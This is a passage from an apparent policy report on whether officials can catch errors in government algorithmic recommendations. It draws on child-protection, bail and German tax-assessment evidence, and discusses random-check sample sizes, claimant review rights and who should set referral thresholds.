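Unlike the rent-support director, who knows that nobody has settled the question of the energy grant, a caseworker with a pile of ordinary-looking files has no warning that one may not fit. Some out-of-scope cases will get past both the detector and the register of legal changes, leaving the official who signs as the last check. Courts have relied on this check. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out that Indiana's supreme court accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges keep the discretion to weigh them, much as Wisconsin's did in *Loomis*.

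For the check to work, an official has to notice that the recommendation doesn't fit, judge the case better than the tool did, and act on that judgement. Any of these steps can fail on its own. The caseworker who hears about the bankrupt employer may not realise that it affects the tenant's income. She may realise it but deduct the wrong months. Or she may get the right answer and still sign the refusal, because an override needs a supervisor's approval and it is late on Friday.

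Suppose caseworkers notice 60% of the cases where a recommendation does not fit, judge 80% of those correctly and act on 70% of the correct judgements. They would put right only 34% of the cases, although none of the three rates looks terrible. Most research measures only the final decision, so it is often hard to tell whether officials failed to notice, judge or act.

### Call screeners who saw the wrong scores

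The best evidence that officials can resist a wrong recommendation comes from a software fault. Staff on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County decide whether to "screen in" a family, which means sending an investigator. The county gave them its 1-to-20 risk score in August 2016, but some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one the correct data would have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions, using data on 11,802 referrals.

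Staff paid attention to the tool. Before they had it, they screened in 58% of the families it would have placed in its highest-risk group, compared with 71% afterwards. But they didn't simply follow the displayed score. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest.

The investigators' findings support the staff's choices. Investigators accepted for services more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the other families in the same band. These findings are useful because they provide a way to assess the staff's choices without relying on the model's own score.

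Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they hardly distinguished inflated scores from correct ones. At the top, the tool labelled some families "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen them out. Staff screened in 66% of all families with the label and 57% of those who had it by mistake. The gap is in the right direction but small. Some of the 57% may have deserved a visit anyway because of what the caller said.

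None of this proves that staff noticed when a score was wrong. A screener who listened to the call, read the family's record and gave the score little weight would produce the same pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they had not. Staff seem to have made good decisions about families without discovering the fault.

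This study is one of the few that isolate wrong recommendations, but it doesn't isolate out-of-scope cases. The model could have scored these families normally with the right inputs. Staff could find those inputs in the county's data system, whereas the fisherman's caseworker has no second database that shows his yearly income.

### Teams that knew what the tool left out

A randomised trial in Colorado gives stronger evidence about results, but weaker evidence about how well officials notice that a recommendation does not fit. In one large county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2026) followed 4,681 children from 2,832 referrals over 17 months. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would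 enter foster care within two years. Using the score was optional, but teams recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), just above the usual 5% threshold. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). That difference is about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not.

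With the tool, investigators found injuries in an extra 5% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards. The teams didn't achieve this by following the tool's score. They investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the high-scoring ones, but they chose different families.

The likely reason is that the score summarises a family's history and leaves out the new allegation, which the team hears from the caller. Before the trial, trainers explained this difference with examples. State law requires an investigation when someone makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A high score from a long history does not justify an investigation if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect.

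Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together old records, so they could concentrate on the report. The meeting notes fit this explanation, since teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes when they had the score. The reduction in harm also came almost entirely from complex cases, such as those where the notes contained words like "unclear" or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

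These workers knew in advance which fact the tool would be missing, and it was the same kind of fact every time. Unpaid wages are harder for the rent-support caseworker to catch because nobody has told the caseworker to ask about them. The trial measures average outcomes for children, so it can't show how often a team saw a misleading score or recognised one. A complex case may still be within a tool's scope.

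The trial also had no group in which the tool decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimated from the data how such a group would have done, and concluded that workers with the score would do better than the tool alone. They registered their main outcomes in advance, but the trial belongs to a research programme whose leaders include the tool's developer, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

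### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

Bail judges in one large American city did much worse. A tool predicted whether each defendant would miss court or be rearrested, and recommended release or detention. Judges often overrode it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined whether those overrides were any good.

A judge who releases almost nobody will see little misconduct, even if her judgement is poor. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen which 70% to release. Nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it using the large differences in judges' release rates. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges almost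 at random.

On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that the sample had only 62 judges, so that 10% is about six people.

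The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others. They overrode recommendations about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. An office therefore learns very little about whether its staff make good overrides by counting them.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. Memorable cases also easily influenced the weaker judges. After hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants who had no connection to that case.

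These judges were willing and able to act, but most of them did not judge cases better than the tool. This is consistent with the Colorado result, because a group discussing a fresh allegation may well have more useful information than a judge assessing a defendant. The main comparisons also differ, since the Colorado trial compared workers with and without a score, while the bail study compared judges who had a recommendation with the recommendation alone.

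The quality of the tool also matters. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data from the first randomised trial of giving a judge risk scores before bail decisions. The trial involved only one judge, but the paper found signs that the tool's recommendations were harsher than necessary. If so, a judge could improve on them just by being more lenient.

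Officials' poor average performance is also weak evidence of how well they handle out-of-scope cases, because these are rare. Suppose the tool gets all 200 out-of-scope cases wrong among the 10,000 rent-support applications from earlier. If caseworkers correct 34% of these, they help about 67 tenants. Suppose they also replace 150 correct recommendations with wrong ones among the other 9,800. Their overrides then cause about 83 more errors than they prevent, so an office that looked only at averages would stop caseworkers from overriding the tool. Those 67 tenants would lose the only check that had worked for them. It would be better to find out what the 150 bad overrides have in common and prevent those.

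### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it. It can lead an official to overlook a problem because the tool didn't flag it, or to take a wrong step because the tool recommended it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to ignore a useful tool, often after seeing it make a mistake.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives several examples of the first tendency in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced ones. Because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, the experiment directly tests how well radiologists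 catch errors. But the mammograms were ordinary medical images, not a kind of case that was new to the system.

Other research finds much less deference. *Man and machine* reviews a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed public officials who used such tools and found that most combined the output with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. Interviews are a better guide to how officials think they work than to how often they are wrong, because someone with automation bias is unlikely to know it.

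Three experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people defer more to software than to human experts. Participants judged teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. In the first experiment, 605 people followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's, and a second experiment with 904 people had the same result. Participants may still have deferred too much to both.

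Participants in the second experiment also showed selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. They were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made no difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination.

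Real decisions show that officials can defeat a tool's purpose by following its recommendations selectively. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a bail tool in Kentucky that reformers hoped would lead to more releases. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, and the number of releases did not rise. In Virginia, however, a sentencing tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, and judges reduced that harm by departing from its recommendations.

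The child-protection studies found no sign of the Kentucky pattern. In Allegheny County, staff were about equally willing to follow the highest-risk label for Black and white families. In Colorado, teams without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and most of that gap disappeared when teams had the score. The Colorado sample included only about 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

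Selective adherence is a particular worry in out-of-scope cases because it affects whose explanation an official believes. Two tenants may both tell a caseworker by telephone that an employer never paid them. If she believes only one of them, she has noticed in both cases that the recommendation does not fit but has acted on it in only one.

### What makes officials better or worse at catching errors

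An official can catch an error only if she can see something that contradicts the tool. Allegheny's staff still had the call and the family's full records. An asylum officer who reads a summary instead of the transcript doesn't see the evidence that would expose a mistake in the summary. Officials with full access may still not use all the information they have. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton accurately modeled British bail decisions with simple decision trees that used only a few facts. An official who decides this way will not notice a problem with a fact she doesn't use.

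Time matters for the same reason. A caseworker who has 18 seconds per file can't phone a tenant, however well trained she is. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier experiments in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely too heavily on software. The Colorado teams could spend 15 minutes or more discussing a difficult family, and the tool helped most in those long discussions. The extra time may not have caused the benefit, though, because harder cases also take longer.

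Officials rarely get the feedback they need to improve. A bail judge may hear that someone she released committed a crime, but she never learns whether someone she detained would have. In the rent-support office, officials can't tell that a refusal was wrong if nobody appeals it.

Airports get around this problem with software that inserts fictional weapons into the X-ray images of some bags, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. A benefits office could put invented files with known answers into the queue in the same way, including a few in which a letter mentions unpaid wages. This would also measure directly whether staff notice when a recommendation does not fit, which the field studies of child protection and bail do not. The EDPS also recommends training staff on examples of the system's failures, and cites research showing that this reduces automation bias.

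Experience gained without the tool seems to help officials notice when a recommendation does not fit. Allegheny's screeners had learned to read the raw records before they saw a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether staff who joined later would do as well. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the psychologist Nicolas Spatola says his experiments linked systems that give direct answers to growing reliance over time. When such a system later made mistakes, people were worse at spotting even obvious ones. His article is a short commentary without sample sizes or effect sizes, so the size of the problem is unclear. If he is right, staff may be most alert in their office's first year with a tool, and a successful pilot would be weak evidence of how alert they will be in year five.

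The order in which officials see the evidence may also matter. The EDPS suggests asking them to record their own view before the system shows its output, at least where there is no rush. An auditor can then count how often they change their minds and check whether the changes are improvements. The Colorado teams did something similar by reading the whole allegation aloud before looking up the score. But they did this for every family, with or without a score, so we can't tell from the trial how much difference the order made.

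Explanations do not always help officials notice that a recommendation is wrong. In an experiment with 220 clinicians, also in the EDPS paper, wrong treatment recommendations did the most notable damage when they came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. For the tenant with the bankrupt employer, the explanation for refusing rent support might read "estimated income 22,000". This is clear and matches the payslips, but it does not help the official notice that the recommendation does not fit.

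Finally, an official may know that a recommendation is wrong but follow it because she fears blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks they reduced the blame judges would face if a release went badly, because judges could point to the recommendation. The same incentive would discourage an official from overriding a harsh recommendation that she considers wrong.

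Some officials avoid openly disagreeing with a tool by changing what they enter into it. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* cites research on child-welfare workers who did this to get a more sensible output. They had noticed that the recommendation did not fit and responded, perhaps correctly. But the office's records would show them agreeing with the tool, and nobody would learn that it had failed.

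### A fixed model in a changing epidemic

Officials can sometimes tell that a tool no longer fits a population without examining individual cases. In *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) showed a prototype to 11 officials from three local health departments in Pennsylvania. The prototype predicted fatal overdoses using a model trained on the prescription records of more than five million patients, and mapped the risk by area so that departments could decide where to send help.

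When developers built the model, prescribed opioids were a main cause of overdose deaths in the state. Since then, a growing share of deaths has involved synthetic opioids, illegal drugs contaminated with fentanyl, and mixtures of opioids and stimulants, which a prescription database is less likely to record. The officials liked the idea of predicting risk but doubted that a model with fixed data and a fixed definition of risk would match the changing epidemic in their areas.

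Of these studies, this one comes closest to covering unfamiliar cases, and the officials recognised the problem from local knowledge alone. However, they were in focus groups discussing a prototype that no department was using. Nobody had to override a recommendation under pressure, and the researchers did not test whether the officials would have chosen better areas. The study is therefore evidence that experienced staff can notice when a recommendation does not fit, but not that they can correct it.

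An inexpensive safeguard may be to give officials a place to record warnings that apply to more than one case. If a health official says "people here are dying from something else now," the warning applies to every prediction for the area, but an office that collects only case-by-case overrides has nowhere to record it.

### Twelve assumptions that the EDPS rejected

The EDPS paper, published on 23 September 2025, lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight and argues that organisations should not take them for granted. It does not interpret the law, so the list is not binding.

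| Assumption | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | Real conditions vary, and a person can help only if there is time to react |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Many systems can't recognise their own limits, and some have no way to hand over a case |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Suggestions steer people towards particular conclusions |
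| Nothing is automated if a person supervises | Someone who accepts an output because a machine produced it has in effect let the machine decide |
| Operators have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences of disagreeing or feel unqualified to do so |
| People and machines work better together | Each can make the other's weaknesses worse |
| Operators have the means to override | Screens may show too little or make it hard to step in |
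| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | They clarify routine cases but may not reveal where the system breaks down |
| Oversight makes up for a system's shortcomings | Subtle errors escape even trained people |
| Operators know what to do | Organisations often give no clear guidance on when to step in |
| Operators are able to do the task | People are bad at taking over suddenly after long periods of watching |
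| Operators have suitable intentions | Targets and loyalty to an employer can matter more to them than fairness |

Officials may have formal authority to depart from a recommendation but be unable to use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers could formally change a person's group, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared questions from higher authorities.

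On intentions, the paper cites a European Commission experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests first. A benefits official has no profits to protect, but may have a target for the number of cases to close.

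Some of the paper's evidence is weaker. The paper reports that Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That rate would be alarming if the tool were wrong a fifth of the time, but appropriate if it were almost always right and the police departed from it in the right cases. The paper also uses Robodebt as an example of staff approving debts without proper review, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that many notices were sent without human involvement.

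The EDPS warns against assuming that combining people and machines will work, though it does not deny that this can happen. The combination worked in the Colorado trial, for example, where the county had trained its staff, told them what the score left out and given them time to talk.

The paper also quotes a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. She concluded that the person can't check whether the computer is following its rules, only whether its decisions seem acceptable. That limited check is still useful for the rent-support caseworker. She can't verify how the model combined its inputs, but she can see that a tenant who went four months without pay did not receive 22,000.

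### Questions to ask about a case

An official can ask the following questions about any recommendation. Each is based on evidence about one part of the problem, and nobody has tested them together. They don't help an official who has no time to answer them.

1. **What relevant fact does the tool not have?** Colorado's teams did well when they combined the score with an allegation that it left out. In a benefits office, the answer may be in a letter or a telephone call.
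2. **Do the original records support the output?** Allegheny's screeners could correct for wrong scores because they still had the call and the family's history.
3. **What would the decision be without the recommendation?** The EDPS advises writing this down first. If the answer changes after seeing the output, the official should be able to name the fact or argument that changed it.
4. **Does the reason for disagreeing bear on the legal test, or has a recent case stuck in the mind?** Many of the bail judges overrode the algorithm for reasons that predicted nothing, and some detained low-risk people after hearing about somebody else's crime.
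5. **Would the same explanation be convincing from a different applicant?** Kentucky's judges accepted lenient recommendations for white defendants more readily than for similar Black defendants.
6. **What has changed locally, or in the law, since the tool was built?** The Pennsylvania officials could see that deaths in their areas no longer matched a model of prescription drugs. If the answer affects a whole group of cases, the official should report it as well as deciding the case in front of her.
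7. **Would the decision be the same if nobody could be blamed for it?** Albright's bail judges were more lenient when a recommendation gave them cover. An official who would override but for the consequences has already noticed the misfit and judged the case, and should send it to someone who can act.

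## Rules that send exceptional cases to a person

An official can ask those questions only about cases that reach her and that she has time to examine. A rule can send her a case without relying on the model's confidence or a caseworker's alertness, as long as a simple program can check the trigger, such as an entry on a form or a random draw. German tax offices have worked under such rules since 2017, and public auditors have examined the results.

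### How a German tax return reaches an official

Germany's states run the offices that assess income tax. They follow the Fiscal Code, not the Administrative Procedure Act with its section 35a. Section 155(4) of the Code lets an office assess a return entirely by computer unless something calls for an official to handle the case. The process works roughly like this:

1. A program compares the return with other records, such as wage statements from employers.
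2. A filter looks for signs that the state might lose tax, such as a type of income the taxpayer has never declared before or a figure far from last year's.
3. The program checks a free-text field. Section 150(7) requires the form to let taxpayers enter anything that they think an official should look at. An entry there calls for an official, whatever the filter found.
4. If nothing calls for an official, the computer issues the assessment and nobody reads the return. Under the Code, in the translation in LawEuro's *I. General provisions. 1st Subchapter. Tax assessment. Assessment and determination procedures*, the decision is complete when the automated processing ends. No official has to reach a conclusion, which was the missing element in Pintarich's case.
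5. Otherwise an official takes over, but normally deals only with the points that the program has flagged.

Section 88(5) sets minimum conditions for using the filter. Officials must examine the returns it flags and must be able to select others themselves. The system must also pick a sufficient number of returns at random for officials to examine in full. The authorities must regularly review whether the system is achieving its aims.

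Officials also influence the filter by sorting taxpayers into three risk classes, which affect how the office treats the next year's return. They do this because the electronic data alone are not enough to assess risk safely, according to *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021), a report by the state audit office of Rhineland-Palatinate.

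The filter checks for lost revenue, so it is unlikely to flag a taxpayer who forgets a deduction and pays too much. Tax offices must still consider facts in the taxpayer's favour, as the German parliament's research service notes (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026). The free-text field is therefore especially useful to people whom the computer would otherwise overcharge. A benefits office that copied the German filter would have to add checks for signs of a wrongful refusal.

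The University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* describes German tax assessment as automated with machine learning, but the finance ministry of Baden-Württemberg says its system uses no AI. The free-text field and the random draw would work the same way with or without AI.

### How many returns officials handle

The national figures below come from the federal government's answer in *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025). The state figures come from similar answers in *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2026) and *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein* (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2025).

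| Place | Year | Income-tax cases that were fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2022 | 12.9% |
| Germany | 2024 | 16.7% |
| Baden-Württemberg | 2025 | 18% |
| Berlin | 2016 | 4.35% |
| Berlin | 2024 | 25.34% |

Officials handled about 83% of tax returns nationally in 2024, so most of them can hardly have been exceptional. Within Berlin, the share processed automatically ranged from 32.92% in Marzahn-Hellersdorf to 0.31% at the Berlin International office. The citywide rise in automated processing could come from better software, simpler returns or a more lenient filter, and the percentages alone can't show which.

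Changes in the law also create more work for officials. Berlin's government listed more than 20 tax laws since 2016 that had caused extra manual work, at least for a time. One reduced tax for farmers and foresters with fluctuating profits, who have much the same problem as the fisherman. The government does not measure how much each law lowers the automated share.

### What the auditors found

The random cases are supposed to show what the filter misses. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the state's audit office, examined 488 of them for *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) and found that officials had handled 60% of them poorly. Some of these assessments were wrong, and in others the official had not established the facts. Overall, the tax offices had set the tax about €175,000 too low.

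Officials examined the random cases no more thoroughly than cases where they only had to clear a few flags. They made further enquiries in only one case in five, and they skipped easy checks, such as the distance from home to work, even when the taxpayer's figure looked doubtful. National guidance said only that they should examine these cases in depth. The auditors wanted explicit rules, including rules that officials must ask for receipts and must not accept a claim just because it seems plausible.

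These failures also affected the software, because the groups that adjust the filter nationwide rely mostly on results from randomly selected cases. When an official misses an error in one of these cases, the groups assume the filter got it right. The state tax authority replied that most of the sampled cases had been handled before new training, and that officials were now correcting more returns.

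Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had found similar problems. Bavaria's finance ministry declined to set up special teams to check the quality of random cases, and relied on training and meetings instead. By June 2025 the state's auditors considered their concerns largely addressed, according to the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025). Their follow-up gives no new error rate, so it is weak evidence that the checks improved.

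### What four triggers catch and miss

An authority can choose among several triggers. The table compares four of them on the three kinds of out-of-scope case.

| Trigger | Unfamiliar case | New legal question | Decision beyond the tool's legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of excluded case types | Catches types that somebody foresaw, such as seasonal earnings | Catches a question once somebody has spotted it and listed it | Catches every hardship request, if the form records them |
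| Claimant's statement that the case is unusual | Catches facts that no field records, if the claimant knows they matter | Catches a legal argument, usually from a claimant with an adviser | Catches a plea of hardship, but not from people who don't know they can make one |
| Random checks | Catch common problems and miss most rare ones | Catch widespread errors, if the checker knows the current law | Catch them if the checker asks who had the power to decide |
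| Clusters of successful appeals | Reveal a group with the same problem, after the harm | Reveal a disputed point that keeps recurring | Reveal it if claimants challenge the authority's power |

A fixed list best protects decisions that the law reserves for a person, because the office can identify them from the statute in advance. Estonia applies a general version of this idea, allowing automatic orders only where a computer can verify every condition for making the order.

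Lists of exceptions work less well when the facts are unfamiliar. Sending a case to a person can also take away useful help. Baden-Württemberg's automatic check of rental income covered at most seven properties. From the eighth property on, officials worked without it, and Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg (2020) found clearly more errors in those cases. Landlords with many properties probably have harder returns, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But it suggests that officials who receive excluded cases should keep any parts of the software that still work.

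Of the four, only the claimant's statement would reliably help the tenant with the bankrupt employer, and only if she writes it down. It is least helpful to people who write poorly, don't know the rules, or assume the office already has the facts. An office could reduce this problem by asking a concrete question, such as "Did you receive all the pay shown on your payslips?"

Random checks and fixed lists can both catch cases where a tenant receives support by mistake. Appeals almost never do, because the tenant has no reason to appeal.

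### How many random checks are enough?

Suppose that 1% of the recommendations the office accepts are wrong. Each randomly chosen recommendation then has a 0.99 probability of being right, and the probability that n of them are all right is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, this must be no more than 0.05:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The office therefore needs to check 299 accepted recommendations. If it finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all accepted recommendations are wrong. Almost 85 out of 8,500 could still be wrong.

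The calculation holds only if the checker recognises every error. If she recognises only half, the office needs 598 checks for the same chance of catching an error. She should therefore decide the case again from the original documents, preferably before seeing the recommendation.

The 299 checks are too few to reliably detect errors in a rare subgroup. Suppose fishermen make up one in 200 of the accepted cases, and the tool gets 20% of their cases wrong. The sample will contain only one or two fishermen on average, with a 22% chance of containing none. The chance of finding even one wrong decision about a fisherman is 26%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 2,995 checks.

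If the office draws a separate sample of only fishermen, 14 checks are enough, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.044. Separate samples need so many fewer checks that an office should use them for every group it is worried about. But it can't do this for tenants with unpaid wages, because no field on the form identifies them.

Rhineland-Palatinate had plenty of random cases, but officials didn't examine them thoroughly enough to learn what the sample could have shown. The state handles more than 1.3 million income-tax assessments a year, so its 2% quota yields roughly 26,000 random cases, including about 130 from any group that makes up one in 200.

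### Letting claimants demand a review

The German free-text field works before the decision, but claimants may also have a right to have a person review the case afterwards. De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, compares eleven jurisdictions using a hypothetical case. In it, a data-mining program generates a demand for extra tax and a penalty from someone whose income has not changed, and the authority's only explanation is that it used the algorithm.

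| Jurisdiction | Route to a person at the authority |
|---|---|
| France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | The taxpayer must give the authority a chance to reconsider before going to court |
| Spain | The taxpayer may ask for review, briefly stating the facts and legal grounds |
| Italy | The taxpayer may ask for review under the principle that a person must be involved |
| United States | The appeal process provides a human decision-maker who can explain or cancel the decision |
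| China | The taxpayer may choose between a higher tax authority and a court |
| European Union | It depends on the field, and the EU has no general power to tax |
| Austria | None; only the Federal Fiscal Court may intervene |

De Bellis lists no review route for Estonia. The Austrian entry may be too strict, because section 262 of Austria's Federal Fiscal Code normally requires the tax office to issue a preliminary ruling on a complaint before the court hears it.

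A compulsory review stage delays access to a court, but it guarantees that an official sees every challenge. In the Netherlands, for example, the authority reconsiders the whole decision on the current facts. De Bellis reports that Dutch scholars suggest compulsory objections are a key way to spot errors in automated decisions early.

An office can use objections to detect a repeated error only if somebody counts them by reason. Suppose a rent-support office wrongly refuses 300 tenants because it counts their student loans as income. If 5% of them object, 15 objections arrive, spread over several caseworkers. Each caseworker might correct two or three without noticing the pattern. If the office records the reason each objection succeeded, it can adopt a rule that suspends all similar refusals after five objections succeed for the same reason within three months, until a lawyer has reviewed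 the issue. The count should include cases the office concedes before a hearing, because otherwise it could avoid the suspension by settling.

The rule must also say what happens after a case goes to a person. Terry Carney's 2017 rulings against Robodebt were a clear warning, but the department was free to continue the scheme. A low number of appeals doesn't prove that a system is working well, since many people who are wrongly refused never challenge the decision.

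### Delay, gaming and staff shortages

Someone who asks for a person to review their case may wait longer. *Message to the tax office*, a help page from the tax-software company SteuerGo, warns that an entry in the free-text field always leads to a manual check and may lengthen processing, so a taxpayer hoping for a refund may leave the field blank. *BdSt-Bearbeitungs-Check*, a survey by the taxpayers' association Bund der Steuerzahler, found average waits of under 50 days in 11 of Germany's 16 states in 2024, but these averages combine automated and manual cases. If a tenant is facing eviction, the office should set a deadline for the manual decision and pay any undisputed amount in the meantime.

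Professional advice on volunteering information is mixed. Legal 500's *Germany Tax Disputes* (2025) recommends using the free-text fields to explain discrepancies. Grant Thornton's *New codes in tax return forms* warns that marking certain new codes for unresolved facts triggers a thorough manual check and may make the taxpayer look reckless. People with the most unusual cases may keep quiet if they think honesty will make them look suspicious. An authority can lower this risk by promising not to treat a request for human review as a sign of fraud.

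Some claimants will misuse the field. A tax cheat has little reason to, because an entry attracts attention, but a tenant above the income limit may write "hardship" because they lose nothing by trying. If 3,000 of 10,000 applicants wrote something and each entry took 20 minutes, the office would need 1,000 hours of staff time. Ignoring short or badly written entries would save time but harm the people who most need help. It would be better for an official to read every entry and quickly close the irrelevant ones, recording the reason.

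The greatest pressure probably comes from staffing. Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, describes tax assessment as a mass procedure in which ever fewer staff apply complex and fast-changing law. Tax offices had about 6,900 vacant posts in 2024. Putting a case on an official's list does not guarantee that anyone deals with it. Auditors examined eight tax offices in 2023 and found that officials followed up too few of the entries on lists meant to catch uncollected tax before the legal time limit (Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg, *Denkschrift 2024 Beitrag Nr. 13*, 2024).

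Officials in a short-staffed office will be tempted to flag only as many cases as they can handle. In the earlier detector example, the stricter setting missed 60 more out-of-scope cases. If a hiring freeze led an office to switch to that setting, 60 more tenants could miss out on a referral even though neither the law nor their circumstances had changed.

### Who should set and publish the threshold?

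German law leaves the details of the filter to the states' finance ministries, in agreement with the federal ministry. The law requires a "sufficient" number of random cases but gives no figure. Rhineland-Palatinate's tax authority was therefore able to cut its quota from 3% to 2%, in line with the other states, without asking parliament.

Parliament should set the minimum protections: a list of decisions that always go to a person, a way for claimants to ask for a person to decide, and a minimum rate of random checks. The minister or head of the authority should then publicly set the threshold for referring other cases to a person, after seeing estimates of how many exceptional cases each option would miss. The supplier and the manager responsible for clearing the queue can advise but should not decide, because both benefit from fewer referrals. If the minister limits referrals to save money,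 the minister should say so and answer for it. An outside auditor should check the results.

Authorities often object that publication would help people game the system. Section 88(5) forbids publishing details of the filter that could endanger equal and lawful taxation. The Dutch state made a similar argument when it refused to disclose the risk model of SyRI, a system for detecting fraud. De Bellis recounts that in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI was incompatible with the right to private life. The court did not order disclosure, but it held that without the information it could not tell whether the intrusion into private life was justified.

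Keeping the exact amount at which a tax filter flags a return secret makes sense, since a cheat could stay just below it. Hiding triggers that protect claimants makes much less sense. A tenant who learns that a person will check her case if she reports unpaid wages, and truthfully reports them, is using the rule as intended. If the office doubts a claim, it can ask for evidence.

An authority can also publish its referral rate, the number and results of its random checks, and the size of its backlog without helping anyone cheat. Germany's federal government would not release individual states' automation rates without their consent, but the state of Berlin published the rate for each of its tax offices. If an authority publishes these figures every year alongside the threshold, outsiders can see when fewer people are getting a human decision and ask why.

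## Who should take the final decision

Referring a case to a person leaves open who should take the final decision. At the rent-support office, it could be the caseworker, a lawyer or the director. The final decision is the act that settles a person's legal position, as distinct from the steps that prepare it. When a caseworker signs a refusal, the tenant gets no support unless she challenges it. The income estimate and the recommendation come earlier, and neither denies her support by itself.

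The law usually treats the signature as the final decision, but if a caseworker signs whatever the tool recommends, the recommendation determines the outcome.

An office can measure how much seeing the AI recommendation first affects caseworkers' decisions. Suppose caseworkers decide 400 randomly chosen applications before they see the recommendation, and disagree with it in 48, or 12%. On all other applications they see the recommendation first, and disagree in 3%. Seeing it first therefore changes at least 9 decisions in every 100 and removes about three-quarters of the disagreements. The office could not learn this from the 97% agreement rate alone.

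### When a score is already the decision

European law does not always treat the person who signs a decision as the one who made it. The leading judgment is *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, from the Court of Justice of the European Union. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

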